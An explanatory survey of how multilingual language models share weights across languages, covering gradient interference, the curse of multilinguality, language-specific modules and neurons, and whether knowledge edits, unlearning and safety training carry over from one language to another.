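# Capacity sharing between languages and the locality of safety interventions

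## What does it mean for a change to a multilingual model to stay local?

A multilingual language model reads and writes many languages using one set of weights, which NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, defines as numerical parameters that help determine what a model outputs for a given input. A large model has billions of them. Capacity sharing is the use of the same weights for several languages. It lets the model apply what it has learned from other languages to one with little written text. It also means that someone who changes the weights to fix a problem in one language may change the model's answers in languages they never checked.

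Developers routinely change trained models to correct false facts, remove private information or make them refuse dangerous requests, often using mostly English examples. How the languages share the model's weights largely determines whether such a change also works for a user who writes in Swahili, and whether it damages the model's other behavior.

### How one model comes to serve many languages

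A model's weights begin as random numbers. In pretraining, the developer has the model predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge body of text. The loss measures how wrong these predictions are, and it is higher when the model gave a lower probability to the token that actually came next. After each batch of text, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. Fine-tuning then turns this text predictor into an assistant through much the same procedure, using a far smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples, typically requests paired with good answers.

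The technical report *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) describes a model with 22.6 billion weights for the 24 official EU languages and 11 others. Its developers pretrained it on about 4 trillion tokens and then fine-tuned it on about 10.6 million examples, 60% of them in English. All 35 languages share one vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and the same 54 layers, so any specialization by language within the network emerged during training.

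Wang, Lipton and Tsvetkov (2020), in *On Negative Interference in Multilingual Models*, distinguish positive transfer, where training a model on one language improves its performance in another, from negative interference, where it worsens that performance.

The mixture is also very uneven. A language's data share is the fraction of the pretraining text written in it. Few developers publish these shares, so Takase and Honda (2026) estimated them in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*. They had each model write 100,000 passages with no prompt, ran a language identifier over the results, and used the mix of languages in the output as a rough estimate of the mix in the training data. For comparison, they sampled Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

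| Estimated share of text (%) | English | Chinese | Russian | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl sample | 43.0 | 4.1 | 9.8 | 6.4 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.1 | 92.3 | 2.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| Gemma 3 | 74.9 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 3 | 73.4 | 22.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Russian makes up almost 10% of the web sample but well under 2% of what any of the three models produces. Takase and Honda checked their method on Llama 2, whose developer did publish its language shares, and found rank correlations of 0.77 and 0.80 for two sizes of the model. This is decent evidence that the method ranks languages roughly correctly, but weaker evidence for exact percentages such as 92.3%.

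Where exact figures exist, they are just as lopsided. *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?* (2026) gives the published shares for an older open model, BLOOMZ: 30.11% English, 0.50% Tamil and 0.07% Gujarati. The dominant language need not be English. *MzansiText and MzansiLM* (2026) describes a small South African model whose training tokens are 64.96% Afrikaans, 19.44% English and 0.02% isiNdebele, or about 3,000 Afrikaans tokens for every isiNdebele one. Afrikaans is a high-resource language in that collection, but hardly on the web as a whole.

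Developers can reduce the imbalance by sampling languages with little text more often than their share of the data. Wang and colleagues did this by raising each language's proportion to the power 1/T before sampling. With T = 2, a language that supplies 1% of a two-language collection would make up about 9% of the training batches. However, this repeats the same few texts many times without adding new ones.

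### Editing, unlearning and safety training

An intervention is a deliberate change to a trained model's weights. A knowledge edit is an intervention that replaces one fact with another, such as the name of a country's prime minister after an election. It usually makes a small, calculated change to a few weights.

Unlearning is an attempt to remove the influence of particular data, such as private or copyrighted text, from a model while leaving its other abilities intact. Researchers usually test it with a forget set of facts the model should lose and a retain set of facts it should keep.

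Safety training is fine-tuning that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests or handle them with care. A common measure of its effect is the compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers instead of refusing.

The source language is the one in which the developer carries out the intervention, and the evaluation language is the one in which someone then tests the changed model. If a developer fine-tunes a model on English refusals and tests it with Zulu requests, English is the source language and Zulu is the evaluation language.

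### Two senses of "local"

People who call an intervention "local" may mean that it changed only the targeted content. For example, a model that has forgotten Hurricane Helene should still be able to answer questions about Hurricane Milton. *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Shao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) matched these two topics for this kind of test. "Local" can also mean that the effect stayed in the source language. An intervention can be local in one sense but not the other. An edit might change only one fact but do so in all 35 of a model's languages, or an edit made in French might leave the other languages unchanged but ruin the model's French.

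| | In the source language | In the other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Target content | Should change | Depends on the purpose |
| Everything else | Should stay the same | Should stay the same |

The upper right cell shows cross-lingual spread, which is the intervention's effect on its target content in languages other than the source language. Damage in the bottom row is collateral and is unwanted in any language, but whether spread is desirable depends on why the developer intervened.

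Suppose a woman in Lyon asks a chatbot's developer to delete her home address, and the developer runs an unlearning procedure in French. If a stranger can still get the address by asking in Polish, the deletion has failed. Shao and colleagues cite the right to erasure in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and the deletion rights in California's consumer privacy law as reasons why developers need unlearning. A right to deletion would be of little use if it covered only one language, and so would a refusal to explain how to make a nerve agent.

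Other changes should stay in one language. A developer might train a model to give Norwegian speakers in distress the number 113, which is Norway's ambulance number. If that change spreads to Japanese, the model will give people the wrong number, since Japan's is 119. Similarly, a court might forbid publication of a defendant's name in one country, but that ban would give the developer no reason to withhold the name from readers elsewhere. Shao and colleagues used legal, cultural, public-safety and diplomatic reasons like these to build the part of their benchmark where forgetting should be confined to one language. The six unlearning methods they tested left forgetting incomplete where it should have covered every language, and let it spread where it should have been confined.

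Language is a poor stand-in for jurisdiction, because Spanish is an official language in some twenty countries and a Norwegian can ask in English. Forgetting in one language is also not really deletion. If a model still gives the defendant's name in English, the name is still in the weights, and the developer has only blocked one way of reaching it. Shao and colleagues accept this and treat confinement as a stress test of control over the model, without claiming that the knowledge is gone. True deletion has a clear standard of success, which is a model trained without the data. Shao and colleagues offer no equivalent for forgetting in only one language, since a model that keeps the fact in nine languages may well carry it back into the tenth.

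### What one training step in one language does to another

Simple calculus shows why an intervention spreads between languages. L_A and L_B are the model's losses on text in languages A and B, and both depend on the same weights. The gradient g_A is a list with one entry per weight, giving the rate at which L_A rises as that weight increases. The gradient g_B is the corresponding list for L_B.

A training step in language A moves the weights against g_A, by an amount that a small number η (the step size, or learning rate) controls:

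change in weights = −η g_A

For a small movement of the weights, the change in language B's loss is approximately the movement of each weight multiplied by B's slope for that weight, added up over all the weights. That sum is the inner product of g_B with the movement, and putting in the movement above gives

change in L_B ≈ −η (g_A · g_B)

The result holds for any two losses that share weights. *GRACE* (2026), a paper on choosing training data for reasoning models, derives it for a training example and a separate target, with an error proportional to η².

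Take a model with three weights, a step size of η = 0.1 and g_A = (2, −1, 0). The step moves the weights by (−0.2, +0.1, 0). Language A's own loss changes by −0.1 × (4 + 1 + 0) = −0.5, which was the point of the exercise. The effect on language B depends on B's gradient:

| Relation of B to A | g_B | g_A · g_B | Predicted change in B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | (1, −1, 2) | 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 | −0.3 |
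| Unrelated, separate weights | (0, 0, 3) | 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 |
| Unrelated, effects cancel | (1, 2, 1) | 2 − 2 + 0 = 0 | 0 |
| Opposed | (−1, 2, 1) | −2 − 2 + 0 = −4 | +0.4 |

Training a model on one language also improves another if their gradients align, which is positive transfer, and makes it worse if their gradients oppose each other, which is negative interference. Wang and colleagues use the term gradient conflict for a negative cosine between two gradients (their inner product divided by the product of their lengths), and they found such conflicts between real languages.

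A zero can arise in two ways. In the second row, B relies only on a weight that the step did not change. In the third row, B relies on both of the weights that the step changed, and one change happened to help B exactly as much as the other hurt it.

"Language B" in the formula can also stand for something much narrower than a language, such as the Polish version of the question about the Lyon address, or a French question about somebody else's address. The same inner product then covers both senses of locality. A developer deleting the address in French wants the French question to have a large positive inner product with its Polish translation and an inner product near zero with everything else. Some unlearning methods increase the loss on the forget set instead of decreasing it. This reverses every sign in the table, but forgetting still spreads between inputs whose gradients are aligned.

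### What the approximation leaves out

The formula treats B's loss as linear, but real losses curve. *Predicting Block-Coordinate Performance via Cross-Curvature* gives the next term for a single training step, which grows with η² and with the loss's curvature in the direction of the step. *One Step, One Lead* (2026) bounds the error of the first-order estimate by a constant times the squared length of the update. Halving a step therefore halves the predicted effect and cuts the bound on the error to a quarter.

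In the aligned case, curvature can make B worse even when the first-order estimate predicts an improvement. Suppose B's loss has a curvature of 10 along each of the first two weights, so that moving either by a distance d adds 5d² to the loss. The movement of (−0.2, +0.1, 0) then adds 5 × 0.04 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.25, which shrinks the predicted improvement from 0.3 to 0.05. With η = 0.2, the first-order gain doubles to 0.6 but the curvature term quadruples to 1.0, so B's loss rises by 0.4.

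The two kinds of zero also differ once curvature is included. If B's loss does not depend on the first two weights at all, no step along them can affect it, however large. If the zero came from cancellation, the same curvature raises B's loss by 0.25, so separate weights protect B much better than cancellation does.

Real step sizes are far smaller than 0.1. The developers of EuroLLM-22B fine-tuned with a learning rate of at most 0.00001, and the first-order estimate is probably good for one step of that size. But they went through their examples five times, and each step changes the gradients for the next. In the aligned case, one step at η = 0.1 changes B's gradient from (1, −1, 2) to (−1, 0, 2). If A's gradient has stayed the same, the inner product is now −2, so the two languages have gone from aligned to opposed. *On Task Vectors and Gradients* (2025) explains more generally that after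 one epoch of fine-tuning with plain gradient descent, the total change in the weights is exactly −η times the gradient, while further epochs add curvature and higher-order terms.

The inner product is also symmetric, so a single small training step in Bengali should change the English loss by as much as a small step in English changes the Bengali loss. Complete interventions are not symmetric in this way. Shao and colleagues found very lopsided effects between the two languages with one of their unlearning methods. A change in loss also does not translate directly into a change in behaviour. A model's loss on a refusal can fall a good deal before the model refuses, so it may answer a user differently in two languages even if the loss changed equally in both.

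## Do languages compete for a model's capacity?

Languages that share a model's weights compete for its capacity, and the competition is worst when the model is small relative to the amount of text it has to learn. Most of the evidence comes from pretraining, where researchers can train the same model with and without extra languages and compare the results.

### How the problem came to light

Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, trained models of the same size on 7, 15, 30, 60 and 100 languages. They tested them on XNLI, a benchmark in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Going from 7 languages to 15 raised scores, especially in Swahili and Urdu, which had little text of their own. Adding more languages after that lowered accuracy in both high-resource and low-resource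 languages, and the average fell from 71.8% with 7 languages to 67.7% with 100. They used the term "curse of multilinguality" for this fall in per-language performance as a model of fixed size covers more languages.

A larger model could make up for some of the performance lost by adding languages. With layers a quarter wider, a model with 30 languages did as well as the original did with 7. Widening the layers by half was not enough for a model with 100 languages to match that. The researchers attributed this to the vocabulary, which stayed at 150,000 tokens and so left fewer for each language.

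The models all trained for the same number of steps, so a model with more languages also saw less text in each one, and that alone might explain the lower scores. Pfeiffer, Goyal and colleagues (2022) controlled for this in *Lifting the Curse of Multilinguality by Pre-training Modular Transformers*. They started with 13 languages and added others until they had 75, lengthening the training each time so that the model saw as much text in the original 13 as before. The scores of the ordinary, fully shared model still fell.

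### Two languages in one model

Wang and colleagues tested the simplest case, in which a model learns only two languages. For each of six languages, they pretrained one small model on Wikipedia text in that language alone and another on the same language plus English. Three of the languages were high-resource (Arabic, French and Russian) and three were low-resource (Hindi, Swahili and Telugu). They then fine-tuned each model for named-entity recognition, which means picking out the names of people, places and organizations. They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of the real names it finds. The monolingual models averaged 86.9 and the bilingual ones 84.7.

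Earlier work had mostly reported such losses for high-resource languages. Here the largest loss was in Telugu, which had about 300,000 sentences against 44.6 million for English, and whose score fell from 82.1 to 76.2. Swahili was the exception, rising from 85.1 to 86.1. Its monolingual model had started to overfit, getting worse at predicting unseen Swahili text late in training, and the English text seems to have prevented this. To check this, the researchers cut French and Russian down to 100,000 sentences each, and in both cases the bilingual model then scored higher than the monolingual one. A second language therefore helps when the first has too little text to train a model on its own. The threshold seems to be low, since Telugu had only 1.5 times as much text as Swahili and its score still fell.

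In these small models, English scores depended more on which language English was paired with than on the size of that language's corpus. English scored almost the same with the full French corpus as with the tiny one (78.6 and 78.4). It scored lower with Russian (75.8), and the amount of Russian made no difference. This result does not fit a simple account in which languages run out of capacity.

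Wang and colleagues then looked for a cause in the gradients, which they compared every ten training steps. Early in training, the Arabic and French gradients each had a negative cosine with the English gradients, while gradients from two batches of English text agreed. The conflict with English was stronger for Arabic than for French. In *HLT-MT*, Yang, Yin and colleagues (2022) found similar conflicts in a translation model, where training on English-to-Czech conflicted sharply with training on English-to-German and English-to-Hindi. Conflict and poor scores occur together in these studies, which makes gradient conflict a plausible cause of the poor scores but does not prove it.

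They also learned a pruning mask for each language, which switches off the groups of weights the model doesn't need for that language. The masks for two languages agreed on many groups but not all, so part of each bilingual model was in effect used for only one of its languages.

### What happens when each language gets its own layers

If some weights already serve only one language, the obvious remedy is to give each language its own weights. Wang and colleagues tried this with feed-forward layers, which transform each token's representation separately; attention layers, which pass information between tokens; and adapters, which are small extra layers that developers insert between the existing ones.

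They scored each design in two ways. In the first, they fine-tuned and tested the model in the same language. In the second, called zero-shot transfer, they fine-tuned it only on English examples and tested it in another language.

| Model | F1, same language | F1, zero-shot from English |
|---|---|---|
| One language only | 86.9 | n/a |
| Two languages, everything shared | 84.7 | 57.4 |
| Separate feed-forward layers | 86.5 | 13.8 |
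| Separate attention layers | 84.8 | 16.7 |
| Separate adapters | 85.0 | 57.0 |
| Separate adapters, meta-learned | 86.1 | 61.5 |

Separate feed-forward layers recovered nearly all of the lost performance but severely reduced transfer from English. The drop was even larger on question answering, where the average fell from 40.1 to 1.7. This probably happened because much of what the model learned from the English examples went into the English layers, which Telugu text never passes through.

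Zero-shot transfer has the same form as a safety intervention made in one language and tested in another, here English and Telugu. If a developer trained such a model on English examples to refuse requests for nerve agents, a request in Telugu would bypass many of the changed weights. Isolating the languages prevents useful transfer as well as interference. That might suit an edit to the Norwegian ambulance number, but not the deletion of a home address, which should hold in every language. Wang and colleagues tested tasks such as entity recognition and question answering, not refusals, so applying their results to refusals is an extrapolation, although nothing in the mechanism seems specific to their tasks.

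The last row of the table shows that the trade-off is not absolute. Ordinary adapters learn only from their own language. Wang and colleagues instead trained each adapter so that the model would predict held-out text well in both languages after the shared weights took a training step on that adapter's language. This improved both scores, but it requires a gradient of a gradient, which takes a lot of computation.

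Pfeiffer and colleagues got a similar result at a larger scale with X-MOD. Each layer of the model consists mostly of shared weights, plus a small module for each language. Text passes through the shared weights and only its own language's modules. The shared part has 270 million weights, and each language adds 7 million. To teach the model a task, they froze the modules, fine-tuned the shared weights on English examples, and then swapped in the modules for the test language. With 60 languages, X-MOD averaged 62.8 on entity recognition, against 58.8 for a comparable model without separate modules. In Swahili the scores were 73.4 and 57.2. Adapters added after pretraining did not repair the damage, so the modules had to be there from the beginning.

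X-MOD kept its transfer because fine-tuning on English changed weights that every language uses. In principle, a developer could train a refusal into the shared weights if it should hold in every language, and train a change meant for one language into that language's modules. Pfeiffer and colleagues tested only fine-tuning of the shared weights.

Yang and colleagues used a looser version for translation, with a small pool of modules that several high-resource languages could share and one common layer for all low-resource languages. They measured quality with BLEU, which scores a translation by its overlap with a human one. From English into French, their model scored 36.2, while a comparable fully shared model scored 34.7 and a model that translated only between those two languages scored 36.3. Into Gujarati, their model scored 14.6, the shared model 14.9 and the two-language model 7.9.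 The modules therefore recovered almost all the quality that French had lost through sharing and lowered the Gujarati score only slightly. EuroLLM-22B still uses the older, fully shared design.

### The price of another language

In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) worked out the trade-offs of adding languages to a model. They did 774 training runs, using models with 10 million to 8 billion weights, and tested the models in 48 languages.

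Part of the study measures how much one language helps or hinders another. The researchers train a model on 42 billion tokens of the target language alone and note its loss. Then they train a second model on an even mix of the target and a source language and count the tokens it needs to reach the same loss. The transfer score is

score = −(d_bi − 2d_mono) / d_mono

where d_mono is the 42 billion tokens and d_bi is the total for the bilingual model. The 2 is there because only half of the bilingual model's text is in the target language. If the bilingual model needs 84 billion tokens, it has seen just as much of the target language as the monolingual one, and the score is 0. If it needs only 63 billion, the source language has saved it some work and the score is +0.5. If it needs 105 billion, the score is −0.5.

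The team measured these scores directly for pairs drawn from ten languages, using models with 2 billion weights. They estimated the rest of a 38 by 38 grid of languages from fine-tuning runs that took less compute. Pairs that share a script averaged −0.23, and pairs with different scripts averaged −0.39. Both averages are negative, so even languages with the same script typically slow each other down a little. Belonging to the same language family also helped. Some pairs showed clear positive transfer, such as Spanish with Portuguese and Indonesian with Malay, while Urdu and Pashto did badly with every partner.

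How much one language helps another also barely predicts how much the second helps the first. Across all pairs, the correlation between the two directions was −0.11. A single small training step on Bengali has the same effect on English as a step on English has on Bengali, but this symmetry evidently does not hold over a whole training run, except between close relatives such as French and Spanish.

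Longpre and colleagues also fitted a formula for the loss in each language when a model trains on equal amounts of text in K languages:

L = L∞ + A·K^φ / N^α + B·K^ψ / D^β

L∞ is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict the next word perfectly. The second term is the error from the model's limited size. It shrinks as the number of weights N grows, and the exponent φ sets how fast it rises with the number of languages K. The third term is the error from limited text, where D is the number of tokens in each language and ψ plays the same role as φ. The researchers fitted the constants A, B, α and β to the data. When K is 1, the formula becomes the standard scaling law for a monolingual model.

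The fit gave φ = 0.11 and ψ = −0.04. With four times as many languages, the size term grows by a factor of 4^0.11, or about 16%, which is the curse of multilinguality. The text term is multiplied by 4^−0.04, a drop of about 5%, because some of what the model learns from one language carries over to others. If the developer keeps the model's size and the text per language the same, the total loss falls only if the text term started at more than about three times the size term.

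To return both terms to their earlier values, the developer needs 1.4 times the weights and 2.74 times the total text. For example, if a model with 2 billion weights has learned 10 languages from 10 billion tokens each, covering 40 languages equally well would require 2.8 billion weights and 274 billion tokens. That is about 6.9 billion tokens per language, 32% fewer than before.

Training compute is roughly proportional to weights times tokens, so it increases by a factor of 1.4 × 2.74, or about 3.8. Four separate models with 10 languages each would need 4 times as much compute as the first one, so by this formula sharing saves hardly any training compute. It does save a lot of storage, since the four separate models would have 8 billion weights between them.

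ψ can indicate positive transfer even though the average transfer scores were negative, because the transfer score is a net figure that includes the loss from sharing a model of limited size, while the formula separates the two effects. A more serious concern is that the formula assumes equal amounts of text in every language, so a plain count of languages is not very informative for mixtures as lopsided as the ones Takase and Honda estimated.

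### How serious is the curse?

Researchers disagree about whether languages compete for a model's capacity, in large part because they tested different models. In *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023) trained more than 10,000 models covering 252 languages, none with more than 45 million weights. For a language with 1 million tokens, adding text from ten similar languages improved performance as much as adding up to 33% more text in the original language. For a language with 1 billion tokens, adding another billion from other languages hurt performance as much as removing 63% of the original text, or 88% in the smallest models. They concluded that massively multilingual pretraining might not be the best choice for any of the languages involved.

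Shaham, Elbayad and colleagues (2022), in *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation*, had already found that interference between languages could disappear in larger models. For a language pair with 15 million example sentences, a fifth of the training data, interference was severe in models with 11 and 44 million weights and absent in one with 176 million. In a model with about 700 million weights, the pair benefited from the other languages. All of Chang and colleagues' models fall in the size range where Shaham and colleagues saw severe interference. This makes the two studies easier to reconcile than their conclusions suggest, although one concerns translation and the other general text prediction.

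Shaham and colleagues also varied the number of other languages while holding the total amount of text in them fixed. Whether that text came from 1 language or 14 made little difference to the language they were studying, whose results depended on its own share of training. They suspected that some earlier reports of severe interference came from sampling low-resource languages too often, which takes training time away from the large ones.

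In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) tested this with models closer to a useful size. They trained models with 3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, keeping English at 40% while increasing the number of languages from 25 to 400. When the other languages appeared in their natural proportions, the English loss was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages. This is a fairly gentle test, because the 375 extra languages are the rarest and bring little text with them. When the researchers sampled the rare languages more heavily, the English loss rose from 2.675 to 2.707, which means the model gave the correct next token about 3% less probability on a geometric average. English benchmark scores fell from 43.2% to 42.1%, which is within the margin of error.

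The same team varied the amount of English. With the total fixed at 100 billion tokens, the model began to do worse in the other languages once English exceeded about 40%. When the team kept 90 billion tokens of other languages and added English on top, English could reach 60% of the total without hurting performance in those languages. Other languages seem to hurt a model's performance in a given language mainly when they displace its text, and much less just by being in the training data.

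Results from 2026 are mixed. *English is Not All You Need* (2026) found that adding languages during fine-tuning generally helped or did no harm. The one clear exception was the smallest model, with 0.6 billion weights, when it wrote calls to other software. *Bringing Up a Bilingual BabyLM* (2026) found little evidence that a second language damaged the first, even in small models. But *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026), which studied converting informal spellings into standard ones, found that performance fell by about 40% once a model handled 12 languages, and by about 52% when the total amount of training text stayed fixed. This task is narrow, and learning it in one language may help unusually little in another, since knowing that "u" stands for "you" is of no use in Turkish.

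In theory, the curse could be much smaller than these experiments found. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the space in which a model represents meanings needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages. But training may not find such an efficient arrangement. Howe and Wingate (2026) demonstrated this in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* by encoding English text in up to eight separate vocabularies, so that the training data resembled up to eight unrelated languages with identical structure. A model could have learned English once and reused it across vocabularies. Instead, a model with 42 million weights took five times as many steps to reach a given loss with eight vocabularies as with one. The penalty disappeared when the researchers gave matching words identical starting values, so an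 efficient solution existed that ordinary training had not found.

Real languages offer more clues, such as shared names and numerals, than this artificial case does. Howe and Wingate found partial sharing in small models trained on real languages. They also found that a second language slowed the learning of English while random tokens did not, so learnable structure, rather than the volume of text, seems to take up capacity.

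The curse of multilinguality looks real but modest for a model with billions of weights and plenty of training text in the language concerned. It is probably still serious for small models, such as those run on phones, and for languages that make up a very small share of the training data.

### What pretraining loss does not reveal

Nearly all of these studies measure how well a model predicts text or performs a task after pretraining, not how it will respond to a later intervention. Wang and colleagues' model with separate feed-forward layers gives the clearest reason not to infer one from the other. Its within-language performance was 86.5, against 86.9 for a monolingual model, so by that measure almost no interference remained. Yet very little of what it learned in English transferred to the other languages. Within-language performance and transfer also diverged, though less sharply, when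 Wang and colleagues added Marathi, a relative of Hindi, to the English-Hindi model. The Hindi score barely changed, from 88.3 to 87.8, while transfer from English to Hindi rose from 61.4 to 63.5. Chang and colleagues likewise caution that their results may not hold for cross-lingual transfer.

The loss is also an average over a huge amount of text, while an intervention may concern a single fact. A large model could store the name of France's president once for all thirty-five of its languages, or separately for each. If it had spare capacity, its loss might be much the same either way. But an edit made in French would affect every language if the name were stored once, and only French if it were stored separately.

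Collateral damage is just as hard to infer from the loss. When Foroutan and colleagues introduced new languages into training in stages, the loss in the earlier languages jumped at each stage, then recovered because the training mixture still included text in those languages. A developer who fine-tunes a finished model on English refusals usually includes no Telugu text that could repair any damage to Telugu.

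## Which parts of a model do languages share?

Languages appear to share most of a model's middle layers and to differ most near its output. Researchers found this by examining the internals of trained models rather than their loss. Most of the methods measure either whether two languages use the same weights or whether the model represents them similarly. Neither measurement reliably predicts whether a change made in one language will carry over to another.

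### Finding a language's subnetwork

A subnetwork is a subset of a model's weights that suffices, or matters most, for one language or task. Researchers find and compare subnetworks in three steps:

1. They score each weight by its importance for text in one language. The score may be the weight's size after fine-tuning on that text, or an estimate of how much the loss would change without it.
2. They keep the highest-scoring fraction and set the rest to zero, which gives a pruning mask for that language.
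3. They repeat this for another language and count the weights that both masks keep.

Foroutan, Banaei and colleagues applied this to mBERT, a model with about 110 million weights trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages, in *Discovering Language-neutral Sub-networks in Multilingual Language Models* (2022). They fine-tuned it in one language, removed the 10% of weights closest to zero, reset the others to their pretrained values, and repeated this until half the weights were gone. They did this for up to eleven languages on each of three tasks: filling in missing words, named-entity recognition and XNLI. In nearly every case, the remaining half did about as well as the full model.

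The half of the model's weights chosen for one language also worked fairly well for another. The researchers trained the English subnetwork to fill in missing French words and measured its perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the correct word more probability. Its perplexity was 3.32, compared with 3.09 for French's own subnetwork and 6.85 for a random half of the weights. On XNLI, Swahili accuracy was 67.5% with the Arabic subnetwork, 66.1% with Swahili's own and 59.6% with a random one.

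This transfer became much weaker when the researchers kept only 20% of the weights. They concluded from this that the larger subnetworks had included language-neutral weights, and that heavier pruning removed these while keeping weights specific to the language and task. They measured the overlap between masks only at 50%, so they did not show whether it fell with heavier pruning.

### How much overlap would chance produce?

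Two masks will overlap even if the languages have nothing in common. If each mask keeps a random fraction p of the weights, any given weight is in both with probability p². The shared weights then make up a fraction p of each mask. Researchers often report the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of weights in both masks divided by the number in at least one:

p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p)

| Each mask keeps | Shared, as % of all weights | Shared, as % of each mask | Jaccard similarity |
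|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64% | 80% | 67% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 33% |
| 20% | 4% | 20% | 11% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 1% | 0.5% |

A 50% overlap between two languages' masks is expected by chance if each mask keeps 50% of the weights, but it is strong evidence of sharing if each keeps 1%.

Foroutan and colleagues compared their results with the 33% baseline. They also pruned the model repeatedly for the same language with different random seeds, which gave similarities of 92% for XNLI and for predicting missing words, and 99% for entity recognition. The overlap between different languages was high, but well below these same-language figures.

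Even 33% is probably too low a baseline. All the masks came from one pretrained model, and fine-tuning usually moves weights only a little, so a weight that started near zero was likely to be pruned whatever the language. This might explain why the entity-recognition masks overlapped the most across languages, even though none of those subnetworks did as well in another language as that language's own subnetwork. The researchers suspected that the task needs local knowledge, such as the names of Chinese public figures. But fine-tuning for entity recognition also took only about 1,900 steps, against about 37,000 for XNLI and 100,000 for predicting missing words, so those masks had the least opportunity to diverge.

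A weight's size is also a poor measure of how much changing it would affect a language. The effect depends on the slope of the language's loss with respect to that weight, and a weight near zero can have a steep slope. Pruning such a weight does little because it was almost zero already, but an edit that moves it a long way could seriously harm the model's performance in that language. A developer therefore can't assume that weights outside a language's mask are safe to change.

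### How separate are the subnetworks?

Choenni, Garrette and Shutova (2022), in *Data-Efficient Cross-Lingual Transfer with Language-Specific Subnetworks*, pruned whole attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, from mBERT, which has 144 of them. They scored each head by how sensitive the loss was to scaling down its output, then removed the lowest-scoring heads until performance fell to 95% of its original level. Different random seeds gave different subnetworks, so they ran the procedure four times and kept every head that survived at least once. This instability suggests that several sets of heads can do the same job, so a subnetwork may be sufficient for a language without being necessary.

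They then fine-tuned the model on seven languages to analyze the grammar of sentences, using and updating only a language's own subnetwork when training on that language. The average score on the test languages rose from 37.6 to 40.4. But adding the same fixed masks to meta-learning, which trains a model to adapt quickly to new languages, lowered the score slightly, from 39.7 to 39.3.

Those masks imposed some separation on the model. Choenni, Shutova and Garrette (2023), in *Examining Modularity in Multilingual LMs via Language-Specialized Subnetworks*, studied how much separation arises without them. They fine-tuned a model on five languages together, then estimated which training examples had most influenced each of its answers. They scored each training example by the cosine between its gradient and the test sentence's gradient, added up over training. This score is closely related to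 the inner product of the two gradients, which predicts the effect of a single training step.

Applying a language's own mask usually raised that language's share of the 100 most helpful examples by 1 to 8 percentage points. Random masks, tested only on German, did not have this effect. So a little specialization arises by itself. For German product reviews, the German mask raised the share of German examples from 33% to 35%, and the share of English ones from 17% to 24%.

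Training with the masks in place did not reliably separate the languages further. Some subnetworks came to rely less on their own language, and accuracy at recognizing paraphrases rose from 74.8% to 78.4%. Training with random masks separated the languages far more. Of the examples that most helped the English subnetwork, 97% were then in English, but accuracy averaged only about 56% on a yes-or-no question. In both tasks the researchers checked, more specialized subnetworks tended to be less accurate.

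Languages with more similar masks also helped each other more, but mask similarity did not correlate strongly with harmful influence, so overlap is not a reliable way to predict collateral damage. This is unsurprising, because a mask records which weights matter to a language but not whether training on that language would increase or decrease them.

### Neurons that respond to one language

Work on larger models has concentrated on neurons, here meaning the individual units inside a feed-forward layer. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, fed models 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text in each language and recorded how often each neuron was active, meaning that its activation was above zero. For each neuron, they divided these frequencies by their total, giving shares q₁, q₂ and so on that add up to 1. They then calculated the entropy:

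H = −(q₁ log q₁ + q₂ log q₂ + …)

A neuron's entropy is low when its activity is concentrated in a few languages. The researchers selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, leaving out those that were not often active in any language.

Suppose there are four languages. A neuron that is active on 60% of tokens in all of them has an entropy of 1.39, using natural logarithms. A neuron that is active on 60% of French tokens and 5% of tokens in each other language has an entropy of 0.72. One that is active on 60% of both French and Spanish tokens, and never in the other two languages, has an entropy of 0.69, so it counts as more specific than the French one. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that the method can label a neuron language-specific even when several languages share it. In the 70-billion-weight version of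 Llama 2, Tang and colleagues found about 23,000 language-specific neurons with about 34,500 language labels in total, an average of 1.5 each. Only 836 were labeled English, compared with roughly 5,000 to 6,000 for each of the six other languages.

To test what the neurons do, they switched off each language's set and had GPT-4 score the model's answers to open-ended questions from 1 to 10:

| Neurons switched off | Chinese | Japanese | French | Spanish |
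|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 2.86 | 4.19 | 3.51 |
| Random | 4.18 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.35 |
| Chinese | 2.46 | 2.31 | 3.56 | 2.96 |
| French | 3.69 | 2.76 | 2.50 | 2.29 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.56 | 2.57 | 2.01 |

The model did worst in each language when that language's own neurons were switched off, but switching off the French neurons hurt its Spanish almost as much as switching off the Spanish ones. About a quarter of the Chinese and Japanese neurons were the same, compared with less than 1% expected by chance. Raising the activity of the Indonesian neurons to its usual level for Indonesian text increased the share of Indonesian questions that the model answered in Indonesian from 40% to 99%.

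### What these neurons do not explain

Later studies cast doubt on whether such neurons hold much of a model's ability in a language. Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, tested a smaller Llama 2 model on multiple-choice questions. When they switched off the Vietnamese neurons that Tang and colleagues' method had found, Vietnamese accuracy rose from 37.2% to 38.3%. Switching off the same number of random neurons instead lowered it to 36.0%.

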